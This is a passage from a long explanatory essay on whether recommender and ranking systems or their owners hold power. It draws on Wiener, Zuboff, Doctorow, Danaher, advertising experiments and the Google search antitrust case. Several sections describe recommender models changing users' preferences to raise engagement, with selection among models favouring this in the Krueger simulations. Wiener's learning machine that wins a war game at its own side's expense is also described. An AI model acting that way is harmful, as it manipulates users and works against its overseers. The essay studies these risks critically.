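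Planning ahead is still far from universal. *RecoMind* calls the switch to reinforcement learning costly and risky for existing systems, and Wu and colleagues wrote in 2024 that Meta and the Chinese video company Kuaishou still combined predictions with a tuned formula. One difficulty is that a new system usually has to learn from records of what an older one showed. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a simulation in which the older system had mostly shown the worst of ten items, and the new one failed to find the best item until its designers corrected for that. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) applies such a correction to the stage that picks candidates for ranking, to maximise reward over a whole session.

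### Missing evidence and short-sighted models

In 2021 a reader of *Human Compatible* asked publicly for evidence that algorithms were already changing what people want, and no direct evidence turned up. The reader accepted that a sophisticated enough system would do this, but argued that people are hard to change, so any gain from changing them might be too small to distinguish from noise, or much smaller than the gain from showing them what they already liked. The reader also argued that introducing someone to a new channel doesn't change their preferences, even if they then watch every video on it.

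A year later Carroll and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet measured how much unwanted influence of this kind occurs in practice. The YouTube and Pinterest papers don't measure it either, because they track satisfaction, visits and time spent, which could all rise whether or not anyone's preferences changed. Even a lasting change in what someone watches may not mean that their preferences changed. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), which draws on a field experiment, explains how a temporary boost to one kind of content can permanently alter a feed because the system detects a taste the user already had.

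The point about noise is weaker than it looks, because large companies can detect very small effects. For the user whom Y changes only 1% of the time, showing Y first and X the other 99 times yields 50.3 expected clicks over a hundred showings instead of 50, a gain of 0.6%. YouTube launched the first version of its new ranking system based on a gain of 0.21%.

The ranking model itself doesn't have to plan ahead either. Companies choose between versions with *A/B tests*, which give different versions to random groups of users to see which does better. Suppose two models both aim only at the next click, but one of them overrates Y. In a test lasting one showing, the accurate model gets 0.5 clicks and the mistaken one gets 0.4. In a test lasting ten, the accurate model gets 5.0 and the mistaken one gets 8.0. A company that ran the longer test would keep the model that changes people, although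 neither the model nor anyone on the staff had planned it.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed in simulations that selection can have this effect. In one test, a program repeatedly chose whether to cooperate with or defect against its own previous move. Defecting always earned half a point more in the current round, but cooperating added a full point to the next. When the researchers trained the program to maximise only its current score, it almost always learned to defect. They then trained many copies side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. This favoured cooperators, because a program that always cooperates averages zero points a round and one that always defects averages minus a half. In large populations the programs often learned to cooperate, although each was still trained only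 on its current score.

The researchers found something similar with simulated news readers whose interest in a topic grew whenever the system put it first. Selection among 20 recommenders produced more accurate predictions sooner, but it also changed readers' interests faster and further than ordinary training did. This happened only among recommenders that were right more than 60% of the time. Below that level, interests changed less with selection than with ordinary training. The researchers also tried moving the programs between environments so that none could benefit from its own earlier influence, which worked in the simple tests but not with the news readers.

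Selection is probably weaker in a company than in the simulation. The simulation copied whole trained models many times over, whereas an A/B test typically compares a few designs or settings, and staff look at the results before deciding and sometimes catch a problem. Pinterest once began to penalise pins that people opened and left within a second. Results on the home feed improved, but longer measurement showed that less active users were engaging and returning less, so the engineers gave those users a shorter threshold. They found the problem because it reduced the numbers they were watching. Those numbers would have gone up if the change had made people more extreme and more loyal to the site.

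## The view that people hold the power and machines extend it

The question of whether machines or their owners would rule predates Google by decades. On 28 December 1948 the French newspaper *Le Monde* published "Towards the machine to govern", an article by Dominique Dubarle, a Dominican friar and logician. Dubarle was reviewing *Cybernetics*, Norbert Wiener's book on control and communication in animals and machines. Triclot (2010) notes in *La machine à gouverner* that the book was only two months old and that hardly any machines we would now call computers existed at the time.

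### A machine to govern

Dubarle started from what calculating machines could already do. One of them could work out a shell's path in thirty seconds, less time than the shell spent in the air, while a skilled person needed at least two days. He expected other machines to find everything in the world's libraries on a given question, to run a postal bank and to play decent chess. From there, in the text that Pièces et main d'œuvre's *Règne machinal* (2021) reprints, he went on to government:

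1. A machine collects information about, say, production and the market.
2. From people's average psychology and the measures a government could take, it calculates how the situation will probably develop. Anti-aircraft gunners already used machines that predicted where a pilot would fly, so human choice did not rule out prediction.
3. Politics resembles the games that John von Neumann had analysed mathematically, but with many players and incomplete rules. Chess machines suggested that a machine could also find a good move.
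4. A state with such a machine would be the best-informed player in every field, and would coordinate everyone else's decisions.
5. Anyone who resisted would have to choose between almost immediate ruin and cooperation with the plan. The state would need no violence, because it would simply play better.

If a merchant hoarded grain to push up the price, for example, the state would have foreseen the shortage and would already be selling from its own stores.

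Dubarle thought this was some way off. People react to the results of the game, so the rules change while the machine is still calculating, and the Gallup poll had just failed to predict Harry Truman's election as president. He thought the predictions could become stable only if most people stayed ignorant enough for skilled players to exploit them, or agreed to leave decisions to a privileged few. Both conditions involve some people having power over others, so people would have controlled even Dubarle's machine. He soon played down the danger. Triclot reports that Dubarle wrote in the magazine *Esprit* in 1950 that the means for scientific government had hardly begun to exist.

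### Wiener's answer

Wiener (1950), in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, quoted the article at length and took it seriously, but he thought Dubarle's machine was "far too crude and imperfect" to take control of humanity. It could not allow for the range of things people might do and could dominate only a society whose members hardly differed from one another. He argued that the real danger was that one person or group would use such machines to increase their control over everyone else. Leaders might even do this without the machines, by governing through techniques as narrow and indifferent to people as if a machine had devised them. He thought both sides in the Cold War were already governing this way. A "machine-like group of men", rather than a computer, made their policy with the help of von Neumann's theory of games.

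The remark about crudeness applied to the machines of the 1950s, whose weakness, Wiener said, had saved people "so far". A better machine might still be a tool, but that conclusion now needs another argument. Wiener's other argument was that people decide what a machine is for. He complained that Americans had plenty of "know-how" and very little "know-what", and told of an engineer who bought an expensive player-piano because he loved the mechanism and had no particular interest in the music.

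Deciding what a machine is for gets harder when the machine learns. Wiener distinguished two ways of building behaviour into a learning machine. A *constraint* fixes some feature of its behaviour, while a *preference* only makes some behaviour more likely. He warned that if the designers of a chess machine don't build in the rules as constraints, it may learn a completely different task. On a social media feed, a filter that removes every post of some kind is a constraint, and a heavy weight on replies is a preference. The owners can predict the filter's effect fairly well, but the weight's effect depends on how users behave.

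Wiener made the same point with two old stories. In "The Monkey's Paw", a father wishes for money and receives it as compensation for his son's death. A machine that cannot learn is like the paw, because it carries out its instructions to the letter. A machine that learns is like a genie let out of a bottle, and need not make the decisions its owner would have made or would accept. Wiener's later book *God and Golem, Inc.* said that learning machines also follow instructions to the letter. If generals told one to win a war game, it would win even if their own side were exterminated, unless they had included survival in the definition of victory. He wanted people to be able to check results along the way. He wrote that he would not ride in the first self-steering car without a handle for taking over if he saw a tree ahead.

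So Wiener thought that machines could do harm even in the right hands. He held people responsible for what their machines did, whether or not they could control them, just as the fisherman who opens the bottle is to blame for what follows even if he can't get the genie back in.

He also thought that some people would be glad to lose control. His "gadget worshipers" wanted to avoid personal responsibility for dangerous decisions, and they could shift it to a device that nobody fully understood but everyone considered objective. Lucien Kalfon, a graduate of France's college for senior civil servants, raised a similar worry in *Le Monde* in 1980, when the average French person appeared in about two hundred computer files. He argued that machines for governing make the people who hold them more effective but no wiser, since people still think up the questions. He also argued that people who hide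 behind the machine give up their freedom.

Pièces et main d'œuvre, a French group of technology critics, republished both articles in 2021, when people had to scan a code and get a green light to enter public places. The group wrote that the machine governs us and that a technocracy hides behind it. But if officials decided who got the green light, they were the ones governing, and the machine was their tool.

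### Who gains and who can see

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and former chief scientist at a company Google bought, argued in *The Myth Of AI* (2014) that talk of machine minds benefits the people who own the machines. His main example was translation. Researchers tried for three decades to find a compact set of rules for translating one language into another, and failed. In the 1990s, a group at IBM and others got usable results by matching phrases against an enormous store of human translations. Because slang and news change daily, translation services need new examples every day, and they take these from millions of translators without their knowledge and without paying them. If the public thinks an artificial mind does the translating, nobody asks why those people go unpaid. Lanier compared this to religions in which people worked for a god and the priests benefited.

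The court records on Google's search engine fit this view well, since Navboost consists of clicks by millions of unpaid searchers. But Lanier's argument is about who profits, and people can profit from something they don't control.

Lanier addressed the question of control more directly with a thought experiment about cheap, home-printed drones that kill people, sent out either by teenagers or terrorists or by an AI program. He thought it made little difference who sent them, because the drones do the harm in either case and society has to keep people from using them that way. It does make some difference to the law, because a court can threaten the teenagers with prison, but to deter a program it has to find somebody who built it or runs it.

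Frank Pasquale, a law professor, argued that the power comes from secrecy. His book *The Black Box Society* (2015) described a one-way mirror, with companies and agencies knowing the details of people's lives while people know almost nothing about how that information is used. A firm may score a worker as "high cost" and never tell her, so she can't dispute the score and the firm doesn't have to defend it. Government does something similar when it puts citizens on secret watch lists without giving them a chance to clear their names.

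Pasquale describes three ways people keep outsiders from seeing how these systems work. They can lock information away, legally bind those who know it to silence, or overwhelm an investigator with material, for instance by answering a request with 30 million pages. He thought secrecy mattered more than complexity at technology companies. Secrecy also hides the reasons for choices that look technical. When Google's video results favour YouTube, which Google owns, an outsider can't tell whether the engineers found YouTube's pages more useful or the company was promoting its own business.

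Secrecy of this kind gives a company power over customers and regulators, but not necessarily control over the outcome. Pasquale's other main example was banking. Bankers hid their dealings from outsiders, but those dealings still nearly ruined them and brought the financial system close to collapse in 2008.

### Forecasts for sale

Shoshana Zuboff of Harvard Business School gave the best-known economic version of this view. Her *Surveillance Capitalism and the Challenge of Collective Action* traces surveillance capitalism to a change at Google in 2001. Until then, Google had used its records of people's searches, if at all, to improve the search engine, so the value of the data went back to users. Advertisers themselves chose which search terms their adverts would appear beside.

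After the dot-com crash, investors wanted revenue, and Google began using the records to match adverts to the people most likely to respond. Zuboff uses the term *behavioural surplus* for data beyond what a company needs to improve its service. Companies use this surplus to calculate what people will do now, soon or later, and sell the results to other businesses as *prediction products*. Google's revenue rose from $86 million in 2001 to $3.2 billion in 2004.

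According to Zuboff, competition drives the later steps. Better predictions need more data, so companies have to collect as much as they can. Eventually more of the same data isn't enough and they need new kinds. She thinks this is why Amazon wanted its voice assistant Alexa in kitchens, hotel rooms and cars. Finally, companies move from predicting behaviour to shaping it. A firm that has sold a prediction that someone will buy a pizza does better if it can also prompt them to buy one. A summary of Zuboff's 2019 book from the Social Science Research Council calls the result a "means of behavioral modification", run in the interests of those who own the data.

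The evidence for the earlier steps is much better than the evidence for the last. Google's revenue shows that advertisers would pay for well-matched adverts, but a company can match adverts to people without changing what they want. The writer Cory Doctorow thinks Zuboff overestimates the companies' power to persuade. Users also end up changed in Russell's argument about clicks, but there the software can find out how to change them by itself, whereas in Zuboff's account a business has a commercial reason to look for a way.

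Zuboff insists that technology is only the puppet. She cites Eric Schmidt, then Google's chief executive, who said in 2009 that "search engines including Google do retain this information for some time". He made a business decision sound like a property of search engines. Zuboff corrects him by saying that "surveillance capitalism" retains the information, but this replaces the machine with an economic system and still leaves out the managers. She calls this system the puppet master and describes it as an "economic orientation" with its own laws of motion. If those laws are as strict as she suggests, the managers may be controlled as well.

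### Can the owners change course?

If people hold the power, owners should be able to redirect a system when they want something different from it, and laws that threaten owners with penalties should change what the system does.

There is decent evidence that people can change or overrule these systems. X's staff can alter the weights in its feed, Pinterest's engineers reduced a penalty that was driving people away, and owners have at times overruled their own systems. But Pinterest's correction also improved the metrics the company cared about. A harder test is whether managers can choose something that makes those metrics worse.

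Wiener gave a reason to doubt this view at the end of his discussion of Dubarle, where he said that bureaus, laboratories, armies and corporations are also machines, made of flesh and blood. If an organisation uses people as "cogs and levers and rods", it hardly matters that they are human. A manager who is hired to raise watch time, and will be replaced if it falls, may have about as much say over the goal as the software.

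Suppose two video apps compete. Both managers would rather rank videos by whether users later call them worthwhile than by minutes watched. The table gives invented figures for one firm's yearly profit, in millions of dollars. The rival faces the same choice.

| The firm ranks by | Rival ranks by worth | Rival ranks by minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Worth | 10 | 3 |
| Minutes | 14 | 8 |

The firm earns more by ranking by minutes, whatever its rival does. Both firms therefore do so and earn 8, although each would earn 10 if neither did. A manager can change the ranking in an afternoon, but if her firm needs 5 to survive and she changes course alone, it will go out of business. Dubarle feared that the state would force people to choose between ruin and cooperation. Here competition forces the same choice on managers, though no one planned it.

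How often real managers are in this position depends on how much competition they face and how much they would lose by showing restraint. Google is much larger than its US rivals in search, so its search managers have more freedom than the example allows, while managers of an app whose users can switch to a rival in seconds have less. The loss from restraint is also uncertain, since it was small in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation but large in Carroll and colleagues' simulation.

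Intelligence agencies don't compete for customers, but they answer to governments that fear falling behind other governments. Wiener saw this kind of pressure in the Cold War.

Lanier went further than Wiener on companies, saying that the line between a corporation and an algorithm was fading, since firms like Google and Amazon mostly exist to connect people with algorithms. He also said that recommender systems can't separate measurement from manipulation, because the people they learn from have already responded to earlier recommendations. He expected "a rise of nonsense" rather than a rise of evil. The measurement problem complicates the idea that owners are in charge, because a company that can't tell what its customers would have wanted without its influence doesn't fully understand the behavior it is steering.

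### Markets made by law

The best reply to the argument about competition is that people also make the rules under which companies compete, so a legislature could solve a problem for both firms that neither could solve alone. In the example above, a fine of 6 for ranking by minutes would cut the firm's profits in the bottom row to 8 and 2. Ranking by worth would then be more profitable whatever the rival did, and both managers could do what they had wanted to do.

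The companies' present freedom also came partly from political choices. Pasquale says in *Interview on Black Box Society* (2014) that when Google was growing in the early 2000s, the main policy question seemed to be how to get law out of its way. He points out that the trade secrecy hiding ranking methods is itself a creation of law. In *Surveillance Capitalism or Democracy* (2022), Zuboff describes the whole system as what happened "when US democracy stood down". She thinks democracies can regulate or even ban it, much as Americans once curbed the worst practices of industrial companies.

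Section 702 fits this view fairly well. Collection continues only under court orders with an end date, although it might look unstoppable because it has outlasted the provision itself.

It is harder to say whether laws aimed at owners work. In a 2022 article listed on her website, Shoshana Zuboff expressed hope for the European Union's Digital Services Act, which sets duties for online platforms, welcoming it as the start of a "fightback". Pasquale gives reasons for caution from finance. Congress passed a reform law after the 2008 crisis, but the firms the government had just rescued weakened it. When regulators demanded disclosure, financiers responded with more complicated transactions. He adds that companies can fund attacks on a reforming politician and keep their role secret until well after the election.

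None of this requires a machine with aims of its own, so it supports the view that people hold the power. But it weakens the view's second prediction, because the more power the owners have, the better they can resist the law. The shopkeeper whose site has dropped to the fifth page of Google's results would then have no remedy from the company or the legislature, even though people ran both.

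## The view that the danger is overstated

The companies and agencies that run these systems say that choice and oversight already protect people. Some of the companies' harshest critics also think the danger is exaggerated, because they doubt that the systems work as well as the companies claim.

### The operators' defence

The companies argue that users shape rankings through what they search for, click on and follow. Nick Clegg, then Facebook's vice-president for global affairs, argued in 2021 that the company had no interest in pushing people towards ever more extreme posts, because it made its money from people who kept using the site for years and from advertisers who didn't want to appear beside such material. The companies also argue that users who dislike what they get can leave, and Google has long said that competition is one click away.

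In *Close Enough?*, Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022) explain that Facebook also takes users' reactions into account when it sells adverts. (Moakler works at Meta.) In the auction for a place on someone's screen, Facebook combines each bid with the probability that this user will do what the advertiser wants, and with a quality score that depends partly on whether people hide the advert, so the highest bid doesn't necessarily win.

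Some evidence supports the companies. Pinterest, for example, found that broadening people's interests increased their loyalty. But people can keep using a service without approving of what it does to them, as Shirali's music listener does. Leaving is also harder than the slogan suggests. Changing search engine takes seconds, but someone who quits a social network may lose touch with everyone who stays. The freedom to leave also doesn't help the people whom a system ranks. If the shopkeeper on the fifth page of Google's results switches to Bing, his customers will still be searching on Google.

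People can't opt out of government surveillance, so intelligence agencies defend it by pointing to their procedures. Robert Litt and James Clapper made this case in 2013. The strongest version of the argument is that the software protects people, because without a filter an analyst would have to open far more innocent people's messages to find the one that mattered. Lawyers and inspectors also review what analysts do, in addition to the FISA Court's yearly approval. If these checks work, humans still direct the agencies' automated systems. But a filter limits only what analysts read, and the messages they never open stay in the database.

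### Believing the sales pitch

Companies make much larger claims about their influence when they are selling adverts. Cory Doctorow, a science fiction writer and digital rights activist, thinks critics such as Zuboff have believed those claims. He wrote *How to Destroy Surveillance Capitalism* (2020) as a reply to her book. In a summary published in Boing Boing (2020), he rejects the idea that these companies built a "mind-control ray" to sell fidget spinners. An EFF notice for one of his talks calls the idea a backhanded compliment, because it assumes the people in charge are geniuses. Doctorow's simpler explanation is that they are "mediocre monopolists".

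He distinguishes finding a buyer from persuading one. In *Cory Doctorow on the True Dangers of Surveillance Capitalism*, an interview on the podcast Machines Like Us, he gives the example of refrigerators. Most people buy very few in their lives, but people who have just bought a house are much more likely to want one. If advertising only to them raises the success rate from one in 100 million to one in ten million, the adverts work ten times as well without being any more persuasive.

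Doctorow thinks monopoly explains the companies' real power better than an ability to predict what people will do. If the dominant search engine gives wrong answers, people will believe them because it is dominant. Apple alone decides which apps can run on an iPhone, so the Chinese government could order it to remove apps that protected people's privacy. When four or five companies make up an industry, they can easily agree on the laws they want and pay to get them.

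Doctorow's search example concedes quite a lot to Zuboff, however. If people believe a company's wrong answers, the company influences what they think, even if it knows nothing about them individually. So Doctorow disagrees with her mainly about how the influence works and whether a company must be dominant to have it.

Doctorow also offers an alternative to Russell's account of extremism. He thinks people accept conspiracy theories mostly because institutions have failed them, as when American regulators allowed the opioid crisis to happen. If such people had not found one conspiracy theory, he says, they would eventually have found another. The two accounts are compatible, since a recommender system could reach people whom such failures had already made receptive. Doctorow gives no measurement of how much each contributes.

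According to Columbia Journalism Review's *How can we fight back against surveillance capitalism*, Doctorow sees monopoly as the problem, so he wants regulators to break up the largest companies and make their services interoperable. Someone could then leave Facebook and still exchange messages with friends there. He argues that governments can't both make these changes and ask the companies to spend their monopoly profits on policing the internet.

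The companies say users can already leave, and interoperability would make leaving easier. But a break-up could worsen the problem of the two video apps, whose managers ranked videos by minutes watched because they had a competitor. If regulators split one company into five, each new manager might find it harder to show restraint, unless enough users moved to the apps that did.

### What happens without the adverts

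Tim Hwang, who used to work on AI policy at Google, questions whether targeted adverts work as their sellers claim. Marketplace's *What happens if online advertising is just a big fat bubble* (2020) put advertising at 80% of Google's revenue and 99% of Facebook's. An extract from Hwang's book *Subprime Attention Crisis* in Harper's (2020) describes advertising as "a marketplace for attention", in which a platform sells the user's glance at an advert. Hwang compares this market to the American mortgage market before 2008. Data & Society's *AdTech and the Attention Economy* lists his reasons: unreliable figures, automated bidding and adverts that mostly don't work. If buyers realised how little they were getting, the market could collapse.

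A review on Jotwell, a website where legal scholars recommend new work, found Hwang's criticism of targeted advertising persuasive. Targeted adverts cost far more than untargeted ones and often reach the wrong people, and intermediaries can take as much as 70% of the money. The reviewer still worried that Hwang was "shouting into the void".

eBay used to pay search engines to show its adverts to people who searched for "eBay". In 2012 it tested whether these adverts worked by stopping them on Yahoo and Microsoft's search engine but continuing them on Google. It kept 99.5% of the visits it might have lost, because people clicked on the ordinary, unpaid link to eBay instead.

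Blake, Nosko and Tadelis (2015), in *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness*, report this test and a harder one. eBay also stopped its adverts on other searches, such as those for particular products, in about 30% of US regions chosen at random. The adverts did bring in purchases from new and occasional customers. But regular customers, who would have bought anyway, accounted for most of the cost, so on average eBay lost money on the adverts. Earlier estimates of the returns, made without an experiment, were many times higher. A shop that nobody has heard of might do better, since its customers would have no other reason to look for it.

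Facebook offers advertisers a more exact test. It randomly divides the people an advertiser wants to reach into a test group and a control group. When the advert wins an auction for someone in the control group, Facebook instead shows that person the runner-up, which they would have seen without the campaign. Gordon and colleagues analysed 663 of these experiments, which began between November 2019 and March 2020 and measured 1,673 outcomes.

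They then ignored the control groups and tried to get the same answers by comparing people in the test group who saw the advert with people who didn't. One method matched people who were about equally likely to see it. A newer method, double machine learning, also predicted what each person would have done. Both could use more than 5,000 facts about each user. The table shows the median *lift*, the percentage by which adverts raised the rate of each action among people who saw them.

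| Action | Randomised test | Double machine learning | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a product page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as adding it to a cart | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as buying it | 5% | 24% | 64% |

For the final steps, the median effect was two extra actions for every 10,000 people who saw the advert. In a hypothetical campaign where 40 of those people would have bought the product without seeing the advert and 42 bought it after seeing it, the true lift is 2 divided by 40, or 5%. An analyst who estimated a 24% lift would credit the adverts with about eight of the 42 purchases, and one who estimated 64% would credit them with about sixteen.

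The estimates go wrong because Facebook aims adverts at people who are likely to buy rather than showing them at random. People who spend a lot of time online also see more adverts and do more of their shopping there. The better Facebook is at finding likely buyers, the more persuasive its adverts appear to anyone without a control group. Doctorow's refrigerator example describes the same effect, but without measurements.

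Gordon, Zettelmeyer and Bhargava had found the same problem in *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* (2019), which covered 15 Facebook experiments and 1.6 billion ad impressions. In half of the experiments, every method without a control group got the increase in purchases wrong by a factor of three. Most advertisers don't run experiments, and many can't afford to. Purchases vary so much from person to person that a useful test can require more than ten million person-weeks of data. Exaggerated claims about advertising can therefore survive for a long time, even if nobody is lying.

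But these results don't support the claim that online adverts mostly fail. In the larger study, 1,160 of the 1,673 outcomes showed a statistically significant rise and only ten a significant fall. The average lift was 52% and the median 9%, so some campaigns did far better than most. The sample may make advertising look more effective than it is, because these advertisers had chosen to run experiments and the researchers included only outcomes that at least 5,000 people in the test group had reached. An advert can raise sales and cost more than it earns.

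The experiments also don't test Hwang's claim directly. They compare seeing an advert with not seeing it, whereas he doubts that targeted adverts are worth more than untargeted ones. To test that, an advertiser would have to split people into two groups at random and run the same advert in both, letting the software choose who sees it in only one group.

### Predicting one person's future

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, have similar doubts about software that predicts individuals' futures, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime or an applicant will do well in a job. In *AI Snake Oil* (2024), they argue that these systems often do little better than simple rules, because chance plays a large part in people's lives and records leave out much of what matters.

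One of their examples is the Fragile Families Challenge, in which 160 teams of researchers tried to predict how children would be doing at age 15. The teams had thousands of facts about each family, collected from the child's birth to age nine. Their best models were only slightly better than a simple formula that used four of those facts.

People's behaviour on a website over the next few weeks seems easier to predict. Gordon and colleagues trained models to predict which Facebook users would take the action an advertiser wanted. Given one user who took it and one who didn't, a typical model gave the first a higher score 79% of the time. These models could use each person's recent behaviour, including up to a month of the same kind of action, and had to predict only a few weeks ahead.

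Evidence that software predicts clicks well isn't evidence that it can pick out a future criminal, which is harder and is what Dyson's argument about the NSA requires. Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism of crime prediction likewise doesn't show that feeds predict clicks badly.

### Harm from weak systems

A poor prediction can still hurt people if an institution acts on it. A worker whom a firm scores as "high cost" may lose a job whether or not the score is right, and she may lose several if other employers buy the same score. When a system looks for something rare, false alarms can far outnumber correct ones. Suppose an agency's software scores ten million people, 100 of whom are plotting an attack. If it catches 90 of the plotters and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, its list will also include about 100,000 innocent people. The agency might then question everyone on the list or bar them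 from flying.

Data can cause harm without being used to predict anything. Doctorow told Machines Like Us that American police had served warrants on Google for the names of everyone whose phone had been near a protest and everyone who had searched for particular terms. He considers this a serious danger of storing so much data, though he thinks the companies greatly overestimate what they can do with it themselves.

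Small effects also add up. The median Facebook experiment involved 7.4 million people, with 90% of them in the test group, and the median share of that group who saw the advert was 77%. In a campaign with those figures, about 5.1 million people would see the advert, and two extra purchases per 10,000 would come to roughly a thousand. That may be enough for the advertiser, but nearly everyone who saw the advert would have done the same without it. Even Facebook couldn't identify the thousand people whose behaviour changed, because the experiment measures only the difference between the two groups.

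## Can anyone see how the companies' systems work?

A shopkeeper who asks Google why his site is on the fifth page of its results may get no answer for two reasons. Google may know why and refuse to tell him, or the ranking may come from a learned model that nobody at Google can explain. A judge can order the company to explain the ranking, but that helps only if someone there understands it.

The legal philosopher John Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), separated two concerns. *Hiddenness* is the concern that companies and governments collect and use people's data covertly and without consent. *Opacity* is the concern that the systems work in ways human reason can't follow. He thought most of the debate had focused on hiddenness, and that even writers who noticed opacity tended to treat it as a privacy issue. Companies also hide their methods, usually as trade secrets, and intelligence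 agencies classify theirs, so a withheld ranking formula is a case of hiddenness too.

Jenna Burrell, a sociologist of technology, used "opacity" more broadly in *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016) and gave it three sources. Organisations keep secrets, most people can't read code, and learned models are too large and too unlike human reasoning for even a specialist to follow. Disclosure deals with secrecy, and training or expert help deals with lack of skill, but these do little to make the models easier to follow. In Burrell's example of a program that reads handwritten digits, a person might look for a loop or a straight line, but the program's internal steps needn't match features a person would name.

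Experimenting on a model doesn't necessarily reveal how it works. Suppose a model ranks a post highly if it is short or comes from a friend, and an inspector wants to know why a short post from a friend did well. She lengthens the post, then restores its length and changes the author to a stranger, and the rank stays the same each time. She would conclude that neither fact mattered, although changing both at once would have lowered the rank. To be sure of catching every such case, she would have to try all the combinations, and twenty yes-or-no facts have 1,048,576 of them.

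### From opacity to illegitimacy

Danaher was interested in *algocracy*, by which he meant government that relies on algorithms to organise information and structure decisions, in ways that limit people's part in them. He didn't mean computers seizing power. His illustration was an Amazon warehouse, where software puts each item wherever there is shelf space, so that very different products sit side by side. The system wastes less space and moves stock faster than sorting by type. But no worker can find anything without directions from the software, and no one could keep track of the shelves unaided. He feared that public decisions could go the same way:

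1. Legitimate decision-making procedures must let people take part in them and understand them.
2. Growing reliance on algocratic systems limits how far people can do either.
3. So reliance on these systems threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

The first premise depends on how much understanding is enough. A tax authority might tell citizens only that its software picks out likely evaders. Danaher thought this too little, because a state that uses force against people must let them examine and challenge the factors behind its decisions if it is to treat them as moral equals. They don't need to see every line of code, but it isn't enough for only trained specialists to be able to interpret the system, which is what computer scientists often mean by "interpretable".

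This is a demanding standard, and existing governments arguably fail it. Few taxpayers can follow the tax code, and most of them rely on an accountant or a lawyer who can. Perhaps the test should be whether someone acting for the citizen can understand a decision well enough to contest it. Opaque software would fail that test too, because no expert could explain a model's reasons to the citizen if nobody can read them.

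The second premise depends on it being hard to build systems that people understand, and Danaher gave three obstacles. Secrecy laws protect many systems, and powerful interests defend those laws. Machine learning produces rules that no programmer wrote, and making them easier to interpret may reduce performance. Finally, programmers add each new algorithm to older ones that other teams built, so the result comes from the interaction of many parts. Someone might be able to take the combined system apart and understand it, but only with a great deal of time and labour.

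Danaher also considered the objection that the threat comes from the programmers and managers behind the software, which is close to Wiener's view that people hold the power. He replied that the systems can outgrow their makers' understanding. Even where they don't, a small group would rule citizens because it knew more than they did, which he also found objectionable.

But Danaher concluded only that opacity counts against a system. Software can help an understaffed tax agency find patterns of evasion that its officials would miss. It may also treat minorities more fairly than biased officials do, although its builders can write their own biases into it. He thought these benefits gave people a reason not to dismantle such systems.

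In *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, Volkov (2025) argues that opacity makes government illegitimate only indirectly, by leading to violations of duties that rulers owe the public and of rights that the public holds. A tax inspector who won't give reasons, for instance, fails in a duty and deprives the taxpayer of a fair chance to appeal. An algorithm doesn't seem to have duties of this kind. Volkov concludes that critics of rule by algorithm need a different argument from the one they use against human rulers, not that such rule would be legitimate.

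The reply is strongest against an imagined state in which software governs alone. Today, a public office chooses the software, acts on its results, and still has duties. If a tax authority can't explain why it audited someone, it has failed that person, whether an inspector or a program made the selection.

Volkov's point is more useful for companies because it focuses on which right a person has lost. Danaher's argument doesn't directly apply to Google, because Google isn't a government and its ranking doesn't coerce anyone. The shopkeeper has no general right to a place on the first page, but he may have a right to fair competition. The best public evidence about Google's ranking comes from a lawsuit over competition.

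### What a court and a leak revealed about Google

The US government and a group of states sued Google in 2020. In his 2024 ruling, Judge Amit Mehta found that by 2020 nearly 90% of US searches, and almost 95% of those on mobile devices, went through Google. To decide whether Google had kept that position unlawfully, he needed to know what made its results good, which meant questioning its engineers about ranking.

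For years, Google's representatives played down the role of clicks when they advised website owners. Its engineers later testified in court about Navboost and its table of past clicks.

So Navboost was hidden but not especially opaque. An engineer could look up a query and see which pages people had clicked. RankEmbed, the newer component, is different. It can find a suitable page even when the page and the query share few words, because it compares their meanings. Systems of this kind typically turn the query and the page into two lists of numbers, $q$ and $d$, and measure how well they match:

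$$\text{match}=q_1d_1+q_2d_2+\dots+q_nd_n$$

An engineer can check this arithmetic exactly. But training produced the numbers, and nobody assigned meanings to the individual ones. If the shopkeeper's page matches "bicycle repair shops" poorly, the engineer can show him the low score but can't tell him which sentence to change.

Pasquale thought secrecy mattered more than complexity at technology companies. Navboost fits his view, but Google has come to rely more on components like RankEmbed, which don't. Some details are also still secret. The published 2025 remedies opinion from the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia leaves out the percentage of 70 days of search logs that RankEmbed was trained on.

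In September 2025 Mehta ordered Google to give "qualified competitors" part of its search index and the user records behind Navboost and RankEmbed. The head of DuckDuckGo, a small rival, testified that the user data would probably speed up DuckDuckGo's work by years. Google doesn't have to hand over the models or the ranking signals it builds from the records, and the government hadn't asked for them. Mehta also refused to make Google share its Knowledge Graph, a database of five billion people, places and things with 500 billion connections between them, because Google hadn't built it mainly from users' clicks.

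These orders are meant to help rivals compete, and the public learns very little from them. Google objected that a competitor could use the records to train a language model that imitated its rankings. If that is right, a rival could reproduce Google's results without understanding them any better than Google does. One order, however, requires Google to publicly disclose material changes to its advert auctions, so that it can't raise prices by quietly adjusting them.

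Mehta acknowledged that the court had no expertise in running a search engine or engineering generative AI, and that predicting the future was "not exactly a judge's forte". He used another 95 pages to settle the details of the judgment, in a *Memorandum Opinion* of December 2025.

Progress on the orders has been slow. They took effect on 3 February 2026, but *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine* (MacRumors, 2026) reported in May that Google hadn't yet had to share any data. A technical committee still had to set licence terms, privacy safeguards and the criteria for who counts as a competitor. *Google Search Judge 'Increasingly Concerned' By Fix Delays* (Koenig, 2026) reports that at the end of October Mehta expressed concern that the preparations were dragging on. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre, fears that the data may achieve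 little once shared, because Mehta cut back the government's proposals so much.

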